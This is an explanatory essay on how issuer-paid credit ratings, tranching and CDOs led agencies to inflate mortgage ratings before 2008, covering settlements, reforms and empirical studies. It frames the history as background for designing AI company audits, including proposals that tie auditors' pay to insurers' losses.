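# Rating-agency incentives before 2008, and whether tying auditors' pay to insurers' losses can prevent capture

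## What rating agencies, auditors and insurers do, and what it means to capture one

Credit rating agencies, auditors and insurers all judge risks on behalf of other people. A rating agency gives an opinion on whether a borrower will repay. An auditor examines a company's accounts, factory or software and reports to outsiders who cannot look for themselves. An insurer charges a fee and promises to pay if something goes wrong. Before 2008, sellers of mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, an arrangement known as the issuer-pays model, and the agencies gave their highest ratings to many securities that later failed. People who now design audits of AI companies fear the same conflict of interest, and some want insurers to help remove it.

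### Credit ratings and why people relied on them

A credit rating is a letter grade for a debt or for the company or government that owes it. The three large agencies are Moody's, Standard & Poor's (now S&P Global Ratings) and Fitch. S&P Global Ratings (2025) describes a bond rating as a forward-looking opinion about the borrower's creditworthiness for that particular debt. Its scale runs from AAA through AA, A, BBB, BB, B, CCC, CC and C to D, which means default. The borrower's capacity to pay is "extremely strong" at AAA and adequate at BBB, where a bad economy is more likely to weaken it. Plus and minus signs divide most grades further. Bonds rated BBB- or higher are investment grade, and anything lower is speculative.

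Default rates rise steeply towards the bottom of the scale. S&P Global Ratings reports that 0.91% of BBB companies have defaulted within three years, against 4.17% at BB, 12.41% at B and 45.67% at CCC and CC. Near the top, the differences are tiny. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) reproduces Fitch's estimates for corporate bonds, in which the yearly default rate rises from 0.02% to 0.75% across the ten grades from AAA to BBB-. To distinguish an AA bond from an A bond, an agency has to distinguish a yearly risk of 0.09% from one of 0.19%.

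Investors relied on the grades because they were public and cheap to use. A pension fund may hold hundreds of bonds and cannot investigate each one, so its trustees often give its managers a written mandate that sets a minimum grade. Ashcraft and Schuermann (2008), in *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit*, found that these mandates did not properly distinguish a grade on a corporate bond from the same grade on a mortgage security. The mortgage security paid more interest, so a manager could earn more by buying it and still comply with the mandate.

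From the 1930s, and much more from the mid-1970s, American regulators also wrote ratings into their rules, such as those on how much capital a broker had to hold against a bond. Later rules counted only the grades of agencies that the Securities and Exchange Commission recognised. The law professor Frank Partnoy argued in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999) that an issuer with a good rating has largely bought a "regulatory license", the legal treatment that comes with the grade, and that an agency can go on selling such licenses even if its opinions tell investors little. Defenders of the agencies point to default records. Between 1900 and 1943, 10% of the debt in Moody's top grade defaulted, against more than 40% of the debt it graded Ba, its equivalent of BB. Partnoy replied that agencies earn part of their good record by correcting grades after the bad news is out. Both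 sides can be right, because a grade may rank borrowers tolerably well and still sell mainly because of the legal treatment it brings.

### From mortgages to tranches to CDOs

Until the 1970s an American bank that made a mortgage loan usually kept it until the borrower paid it off. Securitisation, the practice of turning loans into bonds, changed that. *Securitization and the Mortgage Crisis* (2010), a staff report for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American inquiry into the crisis, sets out the steps. A lender makes the loans. A sponsor, often an investment bank, buys a large number of them and transfers them to a special purpose vehicle, a legal entity that exists to hold them. The vehicle sells bonds to investors and pays them from the homeowners' monthly payments.

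The vehicle issues its bonds in ranked slices, called tranches. Homeowners' payments go to the top tranche first and then to each one below it, while losses fall on the bottom tranche first and then on each one above it. A tranche's subordination is the share of the pool that must be lost before that tranche loses anything.

The commission's staff used a pool with four tranches. Scaled to $100 million, the pool has $92 million of AAA bonds, $3 million of AA bonds, $4 million of BBB bonds and an unrated residual tranche of $1 million, which receives whatever money is left over. The table shows how much each tranche loses as mortgage losses grow.

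| Tranche | Size | Subordination | Pool loses $4m | Pool loses $6m | Pool loses $10m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | $92m | 8% | 0 | 0 | $2m |
| AA | $3m | 5% | 0 | $1m | $3m |
| BBB | $4m | 1% | $3m | $4m | $4m |
| Residual | $1m | 0% | $1m | $1m | $1m |

A loss of $4 million wipes out the residual tranche and three quarters of the BBB holders' money, while the AA and AAA holders still receive everything due to them. The AAA holders lose nothing until losses pass $8 million. A pool of doubtful loans can therefore yield mostly top-rated bonds. Coval and colleagues cite Fitch's count that about 60% of structured products (bonds built from pools in this way) were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate bond issues.

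Real deals had more layers and more protection. Ashcraft and Schuermann work through a 2006 deal of roughly $880 million, which Goldman Sachs assembled from New Century's subprime loans, or loans to people with poor credit histories. About 79% of the deal was rated AAA, with 20.65% subordination. The homeowners also paid more interest than the vehicle owed its bondholders, and this surplus, called the excess spread, absorbed losses before any tranche did. Dealers estimated that losses on an average 2006 deal had to reach about 9% before the BBB- bonds lost anything, roughly twice what subordination alone would have allowed.

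But the BBB tranches were thin. In the New Century deal, the tranche rated exactly BBB made up 1.25% of the pool. Ignoring excess spread, it would be intact if the pool lost 3.9% and worthless if the pool lost 5.15%. Few investors wanted such bonds, so the industry created collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) to buy them. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, quotes a Credit Suisse banker as saying, "So we created the investor."

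The collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, was an investor created to buy BBB and similar tranches from many mortgage deals. Its sponsor pools these tranches and divides the pool into new ones, most of them rated AAA. Suppose a bank takes the $4 million BBB tranche from each of 25 pools like the one in the table, making a new pool of $100 million. It sells $75 million of this as AAA, with $25 million of lower tranches to absorb losses first. If one of the 25 mortgage pools loses 4%, its BBB tranche loses $3 million, which the CDO's lower tranches absorb. If all 25 lose 4%, the CDO loses $75 million, which wipes out its lower tranches and costs its AAA holders $50 million of their $75 million. The AAA holders of the original 25 deals, which are backed by the same mortgages, lose nothing.

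The safety of a CDO depends on whether the assets in it default separately or together. Coval and colleagues illustrate this with two $1 bonds, each with a 10% chance of default, which are pooled and cut into two $1 tranches. The junior tranche fails if either bond defaults, which happens 19% of the time if the defaults are independent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). The senior tranche fails only if both default, which happens 1% of the time. Two such junior tranches from separate pools can then be pooled and cut in the same way. The new senior tranche fails only if both junior tranches fail, which happens about 3.6% of the time (0.19 × 0.19), so it is safer than the original bonds even though it is made from the riskiest tranches of the first round. But if all the bonds default together or not at all, the senior tranche in either round fails 10% of the time, making it no safer than the original bonds.

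The agencies accepted the argument that BBB tranches from different deals would rarely fail at the same time, but these tranches failed together when house prices fell across the country.

### Certifiers and capture

Partnoy opened his article by asking whether a AAA rating differs from a Michelin star or from the UL mark that a testing laboratory puts on a blender. All of these come from a certifier, an outside party that takes payment to vouch for something others cannot check. Buyers cannot test a blender's wiring or read the several thousand loan files behind a bond. The certifier sells them a judgment, which has value only as long as people believe the certifier would have refused a bad product.

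Certifiers differ in how much they check. A company's financial auditor tests samples of its records against evidence. A rating agency mostly takes the records as given. S&P Global Ratings, for example, states that it performs no audit and has no duty to verify the information it receives. People still disagree about what an AI auditor would have to examine, and with how much access.

The difficulty remains even after the outcome is known. Ashcraft and Schuermann observe that for investment-grade debt it is very hard to tell a bad rating from bad luck. By S&P's figures, among 100 BBB companies, about one should default within three years. If three do, the agency may have been careless, but even if its ratings were accurate and defaults were independent, three or more would default by chance about 6% of the time. A certifier can therefore be lenient for years without being detected or punished.

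A certifier or regulator is captured when it serves the interests of the party it is supposed to judge. George Stigler's 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation" established the idea in economics. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture". Political scientists had described captured agencies before him, but he supplied a mechanism, which doesn't require bribery. A firm has a great deal at stake in the rules that govern it, so it will spend money and effort to shape them. The public's stake is large in total but small for each person, so hardly anyone finds it worth the trouble to resist.

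The same imbalance exists between an issuer and the investors who rely on its rating, and between any audited company and the public. Under the auditee-pays model, the company also chooses and pays its auditor, which gives it a direct way to influence the auditor.

The theory has limits that matter for any later accusation of capture. Stigler's thesis was that regulation is "acquired by the industry", and Carrigan and Coglianese think the wording exaggerates. Industries have fought many of the rules imposed on them and lost, and within a decade of Stigler's thesis the United States had deregulated trucking and the airlines, whose regulator is a standard example of a captured agency. Stigler found that states where trucks competed with railways over short distances set tighter limits on truck weights. The railways may have influenced those limits, but states with short rail hauls may also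 be more crowded, and heavy trucks are more dangerous on crowded roads. A decision that suits an industry may therefore be an honest one. Similarly, a generous rating may come from a faulty model that nobody was pressured to adopt, and it is impossible to tell from the rating alone whether there was pressure.

Stigler scorned people who hoped to cure capture by lecturing officials. He wrote that getting a different railway commission would require changing its political support and rewarding commissioners "on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers". Proposals to bring insurers into auditing try to change how auditors are rewarded in a similar way.

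### How an insurer earns money

An insurer collects a premium, the price of a policy, and pays claims when covered losses occur. For example, an insurer with 1,000 policies at $2,000 each earns $2 million in premiums in a year. If twelve customers have losses averaging $100,000, it pays $1.2 million in claims. Its loss ratio, claims divided by premiums, is 60%. Salaries, brokers' commissions and inspections cost another $600,000. Its underwriting result, premiums minus claims and expenses, is a profit of $200,000.

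With 17 claims instead of 12, the insurer pays $1.7 million, its loss ratio is 85%, and it loses $300,000 on underwriting. The insurer can also earn income by investing premiums during the months or years before it pays them out. If it earns $100,000 that way, it makes $300,000 in the good year and loses $200,000 in the bad year.

An insurer that mistakes a dangerous customer for a safe one pays for the mistake with its own money, so it has a reason to look closely before it signs. Mortgage securities once relied partly on this incentive. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that before many-layered deals took over, specialist bond insurers typically guaranteed these securities and analysed the deals themselves. But having money at stake did not always produce good judgment. AIG, Ambac and MBIA, which had guaranteed CDO tranches against default and trusted their own models, were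 among the companies with the largest losses on CDOs.

Rating agencies did not bear the losses on the securities they rated. Some writers on AI audits want auditors to bear losses through the insurers that cover AI companies. Would that prevent capture?

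## How issuers paying for ratings led agencies to relax their standards before 2008

For their first sixty years, investors paid the rating agencies. John Moody published a guide to railway bonds in 1909, his competitors sold similar information, and subscribers who lost faith in the opinions could stop buying them. Many investors lost interest after 1929, when the agencies failed to foresee a steep fall in bond prices, and the business stagnated for decades. In 1970 the agencies began charging bond issuers instead, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

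### Why the agencies stopped charging investors

A rating is hard to sell to its readers because they can pass it on to others. Demos' *Reforming the Rating Agencies*, a briefing from a think tank that opposed the issuer-pays model, partly blames the photocopier, which let investors read the agencies' work for free. The law professor Jeffrey Manns saw the same obstacle to any return to subscriptions. In *Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011), he reasoned that either the public would no longer see the ratings, or investors who had not paid would use them anyway and the agencies would run short of money.

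Charging investors for ratings had also created a conflict of interest, because a fund that already owns a bond does not want an agency to downgrade it. Demos reports that large investors used their influence to prevent downgrades or to get early warning of them. The conflict was milder than when issuers paid, since investors as a group still wanted to know which bonds were safe to buy.

Issuers had reasons to pay for ratings. After the Penn Central railway defaulted on its short-term debt in 1970, nervous investors might want an agency's rating before lending to anyone. Demos also attributes issuers' willingness to pay to the official status that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave the agencies. But the SEC began to rely on ratings in 1975, so its rules better explain why issuers kept paying than why they started.

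The issuer-pays arrangement caused little alarm for about thirty years. A journalist wrote in 1995 that a company's treasurer would probably rank dealing with the agencies somewhere between the dentist and a tax audit. A company can do little to change its accounts before the analyst arrives, but a bank assembling a mortgage pool can swap loans and resize tranches until it gets the ratings it wants. The same few investment banks also brought the agencies mortgage deals week after week, while a company might need a new rating only once or twice a year.

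### One mortgage deal, from proposal to grade

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that a deal usually began when an investment bank approached an agency with a proposal. The bank sent data on every loan in the pool, such as its size, the borrower's credit score and the ratio of the loan to the value of the house. It also listed the tranches it wanted to sell and identified those it had designed to be investment grade, so the analyst started from the ratings the bank wanted.

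Agencies could face pressure before they began any analysis, because the bank chose which agency to hire. Demos describes rating shopping, in which banks collected preliminary ratings from more than one agency and then hired the one that seemed most generous. Moody's chief credit officer told the subcommittee's staff that the practice was commonplace before 2008.

Next the analyst fed the loan data into a model, called M3 at Moody's and LEVELS at S&P. Each model compared the loans with the past performance of similar mortgages, estimated how many borrowers would default and how much each default would cost, and calculated the cushion the upper tranches needed. If the cushion was 30%, the bank could sell 70% of the pool as AAA. For a CDO, the models used the existing grades of the mortgage tranches inside it without reanalyzing the loans.

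Rating agencies accepted sellers' loan data without checking it. Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005, said that managers discouraged analysts from even using the words "due diligence" for fear of legal liability. In November 2007 Fitch reviewed the files of 45 subprime loans and found signs of fraud or misrepresentation in almost every one, which showed that an agency could detect such problems by checking loan files. The sample cannot show how common fraud was in the whole market, because Fitch deliberately picked risky loans, many of which had missed early payments.

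Banks often knew a good deal about the agencies' rating models. In February 2006 a Citigroup banker worried that a deal already on offer to investors would fail S&P's new CDO model, and asked in advance for an exception if it did. A manager at an investment firm told S&P about an error in the same model's assumptions. But others complained of a "black box", and a Morgan Stanley banker protested that Moody's had changed its method without publishing the new one. A bank that understood the model could design a deal that barely passed. According to Demos, the agencies often sold separate advice that helped clients do this.

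The analyst then compared the model's cushion with the one in the bank's proposal, and the two sides negotiated. Timing helped the bank. In March 2007, a Deutsche Bank banker told Moody's that its objection had come too late because the bank had already marketed the deal. Analysts often gave way "for this deal only", and the next banker would cite the exception as a precedent. In a message resisting one such request from Morgan Stanley, an S&P manager reminded the banker how often he had helped on tight deals before.

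Banks could also ask for a different analyst. Richard Michalek, a lawyer at Moody's who read deal documents closely, testified that Credit Suisse First Boston, Merrill Lynch and Goldman Sachs each asked Moody's to replace him, and his superior confirmed it. Yuri Yoshizawa, who ran the group, agreed that she had moved analysts off certain banks' deals. She said she did it to protect the analysts from abusive bankers, but she could not recall ever banning a banker instead.

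Finally, the analyst made a recommendation to a committee, which voted on it. The agency told the bank the result before anyone else. If the bank accepted, the agency published the rating. If not, the bank could appeal, alter the tranches or go to another agency, and investors would not hear of the rating it had rejected. The agency usually earned its main fee only when it issued the rating, although under some contracts it received a smaller sum for unfinished work. Demos concludes that the agencies were in effect paid per rating, and so had no reason to call a security too complicated to rate.

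The bank's influence continued after a security was rated. The agencies had promised to monitor each security for as long as it existed, and issuers also paid for that monitoring, with fees generally between $5,000 and $50,000.

In the spring of 2007, S&P was rating a $1.5 billion CDO called Vertical ABS CDO 2007-1. S&P's analysts reported that the UBS banker in charge had refused three times to model the payments by S&P's rules. One S&P director saw no reason to tolerate this and added that the deals were "likely not to perform", but the analysts kept working on the rating. In their model, the tranche meant to be BBB fell short by a hundredth of a percentage point, and they tried many ways to make it pass. A day later one of them found a mistake that had made the model too harsh, and the tranche passed. On April 10, S&P gave eight of the nine tranches investment grades, three of them AAA.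 By October Moody's had cut all but one to junk, and the CDO went into liquidation in 2008.

The mistake may well have been real, but the analysts looked for it because the deal had failed. When a deal passed, nobody had the same reason to check the model for errors that made it too lenient, so even honest corrections would have tended to raise ratings.

Agencies also sometimes resisted pressure from issuers. In June 2007 Merrill Lynch agreed to pay a higher fee on a CDO and said it assumed that Moody's would work towards "some middle ground with respect to the ratings". Moody's replied that the fee and the analysis should be unrelated.

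### What a better grade was worth

A bank could gain substantially from a small concession by a rating agency. Suppose the bank is selling a $1 billion pool, and investors want 1.5 percentage points a year more interest on BBB bonds than on AAA bonds. The agency initially places 2% of the pool, or $20 million, in a BBB tranche. If it then agrees to move that $20 million into the AAA tranche, the bank saves 1.5% of $20 million, which is $300,000 a year, or $1.2 million over four years if none of the $20 million is repaid in that time.

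S&P generally charged between $40,000 and $135,000 to rate a mortgage deal, and between $30,000 and $750,000 to rate a CDO. One year's saving in the example is more than twice the top fee for a mortgage deal, so the bank has a strong reason to choose the agency that allows the largest AAA tranche, even if its fee is higher.

In a similar real case in 2004, S&P lost a Japanese mortgage deal because it had asked for a cushion at least 10% larger than Moody's had. If that means a tenth larger rather than ten percentage points, a 10% increase would turn a 20% cushion into 22%, a difference of the same 2% of the pool. One S&P employee wrote that the firm had to address the difference before future deals.

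An agency earned the same fee for a strict grade as for a lenient one, provided the bank accepted the grade. By being strict, it risked losing that fee and the fees from the bank's later deals. S&P earned about $265 million in 2006 from rating roughly 1,600 mortgage deals and 340 mortgage-related CDOs, or around $137,000 a deal. If a bank brought fifty deals a year at that price, one dispute would put almost $7 million a year at risk, while the losses from a lenient grade would fall on investors years later.

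### Market share and the models

Between 2002 and 2006 Moody's revenue from these ratings rose from about $61 million to about $260 million, and S&P's grew just as fast. Structured products made up 36% of S&P's ratings revenue in 2002 and 49% in 2007. Eric Kolchinsky, who ran part of Moody's CDO business, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that senior managers sent round market-share figures and expected an explanation for every missed deal. He said managers understood that they would lose their jobs if market share fell. In October 2007, while Moody's was downgrading CDOs daily, its CDO managers were asked by email whether a fall in share from over 98% of deals to 94% was a reason for concern.

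Michalek described a meeting in which Brian Clarkson, who led the structured finance group and later became Moody's president, asked him to explain why he should keep his job. Clarkson had asked the banks which analysts were difficult and had heard Michalek's name. Mark Froeba, another former Moody's employee, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that analysts had lost their jobs for identifying risks and describing them accurately. These accounts come from people who had left the firm, some of them unhappily, but managers who stayed described the same priorities in emails.

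The share figures also cast doubt on the simplest account of rating shopping, in which banks drop the stricter agency. S&P often rated 92% or more of mortgage deals, and Moody's rated almost all CDOs, so banks cannot often have dropped either one. A strict agency instead had to fear losing its usual place to Fitch. In 2006 a UBS banker warned S&P that its new method would kill S&P's mortgage business and might force UBS to use only Moody's and Fitch. Such a threat can work without being carried out, so emails cannot settle how much grades moved. Statistical studies have tried to measure the effect.

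Not every ratings group relaxed its standards. In 2003 Clarkson reported that Moody's share of ratings on commercial mortgage securities had fallen from 84% to 75%, mainly because competitors had eased their standards. The team had still met its target. In home mortgages and CDOs, however, the agencies loosened their standards in response to one another. In August 2004 Moody's changed its method in a way that raised grades on subprime securities. About a week later S&P managers arranged a meeting on adjusting their CDO criteria because of the "ongoing threat of losing deals". Richard Gugliada, who ran S&P's CDO ratings, later called the competition a market-share war and admitted that he had ordered some of the relaxation, knowing it was wrong.

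S&P also held back better models. In March 2005 Frank Parisi, a research director, wrote that S&P could have released a new version of LEVELS months earlier if it had not needed to "massage" its figures for subprime and Alt-A loans to protect its market share. (Alt-A loans are made with little or no proof of income.) Raiter testified that his analysts had developed better ways to estimate defaults, but management did not pay to introduce them because S&P already rated almost every deal and a better model would not increase revenue. S&P's new CDO model, Evaluator 3, seemed ready in the summer of 2005, but S&P did not adopt it for more than another year.

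Poor data caused some of the failure. The agencies had little data on the new kinds of loans, and most of it came from years when house prices were rising. A former Moody's manager compared this to using a century of Antarctic weather to forecast the weather in Hawaii. In 2002 S&P bought data on about 640,000 loans and derived an equation from them, but the equation predicted fewer defaults on adjustable-rate loans than on fixed-rate ones. S&P thought this was implausible and left the equation out of its model. Moody's bought almost no new loan data for its mortgage model between 2002 and 2006.

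The most important assumption in rating CDOs was how often mortgage securities would default together. Gugliada told investigators that S&P had set the figure at 40 out of 100, against 30 for corporate bonds, and that after the crisis it appeared the figure should have been 80 or 90. S&P had recognized that mortgage securities were more likely to default together than companies, but it badly underestimated how much more. It is unclear whether an agency paid by investors would have chosen a higher number. Gary Witt, who worked on the equivalent problem at Moody's, did not think in 2005 that its CDO ratings were wrong. He complained that Moody's spent far too little on getting them right, and he did much of the work himself on nights and weekends.

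In 2006 both agencies finally tightened their mortgage models. S&P required 40% more protection for investment-grade subprime tranches, so a cushion of 20% of the pool, for example, would have to grow to 28%. Moody's raised its requirement by about 30%. Both applied the new standards only to new deals, saying that an existing pool's payment record predicted its losses better than a model could. But many of the loans were less than a year old and had hardly any record. Several S&P managers and analysts told the subcommittee that the real reasons were a shortage of staff and fear of disrupting the market.

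The old grades also affected new CDOs. A CDO's model took existing grades as given, so a tranche rated BBB under the old standard could go into a new CDO as though it had met the new one. Banks noticed the gap between the standards. In a message the subcommittee obtained, a CDO trader mentioned a theory in the market that sellers had crammed bad loans into deals in late June 2006 to get the deals rated before S&P's model changed.

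### Too few analysts

An agency can also be lenient because its analysts have no time to object. SEC examiners found that between 2002 and 2006 the number of mortgage deals Moody's rated grew by 137% and the number of CDOs by 700%. At S&P the increases were 130% and more than 900%. In 1999 a group of seven lawyers at Moody's handled 40 to 60 CDOs a year. By 2006 about twelve lawyers handled more than 600, so the load per lawyer rose from around seven deals to fifty. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission calculated in its final report that in 2006 Moody's gave its top grade to thirty mortgage-related securities every working day.

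Monitoring was even more thinly staffed. In 2007 Moody's had 26 people watching more than 13,000 CDO securities. When Moody's was about to publish the number of staff, an employee suggested leaving it out. At S&P, Ernestine Warner's team was responsible for 5,900 mortgage deals in the spring of 2006, and by December it had not updated the data on nearly 1,000 of them for over a month. Almost half her staff had also been helping to rate new deals, which brought in larger fees. Warner told investigators that she had had enough resources, although she had repeatedly asked for more in emails over two years.

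In an instant message of April 2007, an S&P analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Raymond McDaniel, Moody's chief executive, agreed at the Senate hearing that the firm had been short of staff, and said it could not fill vacancies as fast as the market grew. That may be true, but the agencies' operating margins averaged 53% between 2000 and 2007, so they could have offered higher pay or turned work away.

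The SEC announced the results of its own examinations in 2008. Lori Richards, who directed them, said her staff had found shortcomings in the ratings process at every firm they examined and that all the firms had agreed to broad reforms.

### The downgrades of 2007 and 2008

House prices peaked in 2006, and by January 2007 borrowers were behind on nearly 10% of subprime loans, but the agencies kept giving AAA ratings. In the first week of July 2007, S&P issued more than 1,500 new ratings on mortgage securities, almost as many as in an average month that spring. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations suspected that S&P was rushing to collect fees before the bad news came out, but it had no document that proved this.

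On July 10 S&P announced that it might downgrade 612 subprime securities, and two days later it downgraded 498 of them. Moody's downgraded 399 on July 10. Neither agency gave investigators any meaningful record of how it made its decision, but a UBS email from July 5 describes Moody's meeting investment banks to discuss the coming downgrades. On January 30, 2008, S&P downgraded or put on watch more than 8,200 securities, with an original value of about $534 billion.

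Even then the agencies kept rating new CDOs. In August 2007 Kolchinsky warned his superiors that Moody's was already reviewing deals from that spring for downgrade. In July Moody's had given its top grade to seven tranches of a $1.6 billion CDO called Delphinus, and in August S&P gave AAA to six of them. All of these tranches had been downgraded to junk by the end of 2008.

The subcommittee published figures from BlackRock, the asset manager, for the share of AAA mortgage securities that had fallen to junk by February 2010. In the table, an option ARM is a loan that lets the borrower pay less than the interest due, with the unpaid interest added to the debt.

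| Year of issue | Prime, fixed rate | Alt-A, adjustable rate | Option ARM | Subprime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 3% | 17% | 50% | 11% |
| 2005 | 39% | 81% | 76% | 53% |
| 2006 | 81% | 98% | 97% | 93% |
| 2007 | 92% | 96% | 97% | 91% |

A junk rating signals a higher risk of loss but is not itself a loss, so the table overstates what AAA investors finally lost. It also shows that the damage went well beyond subprime lending. Securities backed by fixed-rate loans to good borrowers did almost as badly if banks issued them in 2006 or 2007. Agencies could have produced this pattern by lowering their standards each year under commercial pressure, or by using the same poor model throughout while lending got worse and house prices approached their peak.

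The subcommittee called the mass downgrades perhaps the most important immediate trigger of the financial crisis. Funds whose rules required investment-grade bonds had to sell, few buyers remained, and the market for the securities collapsed. But mortgage lenders had been failing since December 2006, and the losses would have come whatever the agencies did. Earlier downgrades would have spread the shock over a longer period and perhaps discouraged some of the worst lending.

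### What the agencies admitted

Investors who sued the agencies mostly failed, because courts accepted that ratings were opinions constitutionally protected as free speech. Governments had more success. In February 2015 S&P and its parent company agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the Justice Department, nineteen states and the District of Columbia. S&P did not admit to breaking the law, but in an agreed statement of facts it acknowledged that it had promised investors ratings free of any influence from business relationships. It also acknowledged that its decisions about testing and releasing updates to its CDO model, including the delay to Evaluator 3, had depended partly on how an update would affect its relations with issuers.

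In January 2017 Moody's settled with the Justice Department, 21 states and the District of Columbia for almost $864 million. It acknowledged that it had rated some mortgage securities and CDOs by a more lenient standard than the one it had published, without telling the public. Moody's did not admit to breaking the law, and it promised to keep its commercial and rating work separate.

S&P's payment was about five times its 2006 revenue from mortgage-related ratings, and Moody's was a little over three times. But the payments came eight to ten years after the ratings, and shareholders bore the cost. An executive like Clarkson, who received $3.8 million in 2006, had collected the pay that came with the growth years earlier.

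### What reform changed and left alone

Congress put the rating agencies under SEC supervision with the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006, but the act barred the SEC from regulating the substance of their models. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations was still criticizing this restriction in 2011. Raiter (2010), in *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter*, listed weak SEC oversight first among several reasons for the agencies' failure.

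Later rules limited some of the ways issuers could pressure agencies. Since 2009 the SEC has barred agencies from rating securities that they advised banks on structuring. Banks must also share the data they give a hired agency with other recognised agencies, so that competitors can publish unpaid ratings. Rules adopted in 2014 bar sales staff from taking part in rating decisions. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American law passed in response to the crisis, created an SEC office that examines every recognised agency each year. It also told federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules, which reduced the legal value of a high rating.

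Dodd-Frank tried to make the agencies liable as experts for ratings printed in securities' offering documents. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers print their ratings there. Manns recounts that the SEC suspended its requirement to print them, first for six months and then indefinitely, because it feared the market would freeze.

None of this changed who chose the agency. Demos supported a plan by the economist David Raboy for an independent clearinghouse that would assign each security to an agency at random and pay for the work from a fee on financial transactions. Agencies with better records would get more assignments. Manns preferred a board that would charge debt buyers a small fee and ask agencies to bid on price and on the checks they promised to carry out. He would also have let buyers sue agencies for gross negligence. He accepted that government or the industry might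 capture the board, and proposed filling it with independent experts or balanced numbers from each side.

Either plan would remove the bank's power to shop for ratings, but judging the agencies' records would be harder. Demos suggested counting how often investment-grade bonds default or lose much of their value. As late as September 2007, however, S&P reported that only 0.04% of the mortgage securities it had first rated AAA had ever defaulted. Throughout the boom, a clearinghouse that relied on defaults would have seen little difference between a strict agency and a lenient one, and might have kept sending work to both.

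In May 2010, the Senate voted for Senator Al Franken's proposal to create a board that would choose the first agency to rate each structured product. The final act replaced the board with an order to the SEC to study the idea. The SEC's staff reported in December 2012 and recommended a public discussion, which the SEC held in May 2013. The SEC has never set up a system for assigning ratings.

By the SEC's count in January 2011, agencies paid by issuers had produced 99% of outstanding ratings. A few small agencies still sell subscriptions to investors, but the three large ones charge issuers. S&P Global Ratings says in its standard notice to readers that it is normally paid by the issuers or underwriters of the securities it rates.

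## How much of the rating failure the payment model explains

Economists have tried to measure how much pressure from issuers raised the agencies' ratings. Their results bear on two claims that critics of the agencies often treat as one. The first is that the issuer-pays model inflated ratings. The second is that this bias caused most of the failure, so agencies paid by someone else would have got the ratings roughly right.

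Rhee (2014), in *On Duopoly and Compensation Games in the Credit Rating Industry*, wrote that the crisis "almost certainly would not have occurred" if the agencies had performed properly, and blamed their performance on issuers' fees and a lack of competition. But even if the crisis depended on bad ratings, issuers' fees may not have caused them. Other possible causes are the agencies' assumptions about house prices, their limited data on untested products, and the rules that gave investors as well as sellers a reason to want high grades.

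### Inflated ratings and mistaken ratings

A rating is inflated when it is better than the agency's own evidence or method supports. It is mistaken when the agency follows its method honestly but the method is wrong. Investors lose the same money either way, so losses and downgrades alone cannot show which occurred. Changing who pays the agency might stop it from inflating ratings but would not by itself correct honest errors.

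The law professor Claire Hill, in *Why Did Rating Agencies Do Such a Bad Job Rating Subprime Securities?* (2010), recounts a case of rating inflation that began as a mistake and had nothing to do with house prices. In August 2006 Moody's gave its top grade to a new product, the constant proportion debt obligation, a collection of bets on the creditworthiness of hundreds of European and American companies. S&P also rated it AAA. Fitch, which nobody had hired to rate these products, found, using its own models, that they were barely above junk. Moody's later discovered an error in its computer code that might have raised the rating by as many as four grades. Its rating committee corrected the code without telling investors, then adopted two other changes that kept new deals at AAA. It dropped a third change because, according to an internal document, "it did not help the rating".

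Few cases have such a record, so to find inflated ratings in large samples, researchers need other evidence of what the agency would have concluded without a fee at stake. They have used the output of the agency's model, the assumptions of another department in the same firm, and the ratings the agency gave to less valuable clients.

### Grades above the agency's own model

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) uses one large agency's records on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. According to these records, the agency's model allowed an average of 63.4% of each pool to be rated AAA, but the agency gave AAA to 75.5%. The agency departed from its model in the issuer's favour in 84% of cases.

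The extra 12.1 points reduced the cushion protecting AAA investors from 36.6% of the pool to 24.5%. If a $100 million pool lost $30 million, an AAA tranche of the size the model allowed would lose nothing, but the tranche the agency approved would lose $5.5 million.

The agency increased the AAA share most for CDOs with the lowest model results. In the lowest fifth, it raised the share from 42.6% to 69.4%, while in the highest fifth it hardly changed the share. As a result, deals with very different contents ended up with AAA tranches of similar size.

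Agencies had always said that their committees looked beyond the model to factors such as the manager's experience, insurance and emergency credit lines. Griffin and Tang found that these factors explained almost none of the committees' adjustments. CDOs that received more generous adjustments also had more downgrades by July 2009, even after allowing for the type of CDO and the year of issue. If the adjustments had reflected sound judgment, those CDOs should have held up better.

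The agency also relaxed the standard it used in the model. It published a maximum probability of default for each grade, but until April 2007 only about 1% of AAA tranches met the published AAA limit, and more than 90% met only the AA limit. New deals then began to comply, but the agency kept monitoring older deals by the looser standard. The looser standard added a further 2.7 points of AAA. In the journal version of the paper, Griffin and Tang (2012) concluded that, accounting for both departures, the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB grade.

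This is strong evidence that one agency inflated its ratings, though we can infer little about its motive. A committee might have raised grades to win fees or because it thought the model was too strict. Griffin and Tang also acknowledge that they cannot rule out a legitimate reason for the higher grades that is missing from their data.

Another Griffin and Tang paper, *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (2011), bears more directly on motive. It compares the division of one agency that rated new CDOs with the surveillance department that monitored them afterwards. The rating division used more favourable assumptions, and changes in the pool, the time between the two reports and the market's collapse in 2007 did not explain the gap. The CDOs that got the more favourable treatment were more likely to be downgraded later. If the rating division had followed the surveillance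 department's procedures, about one CDO in five would have had an AAA tranche that failed a key test. Both departments assessed the same deals for the same agency, but only the rating division could lose a deal by being strict.

### Which issuers got better grades

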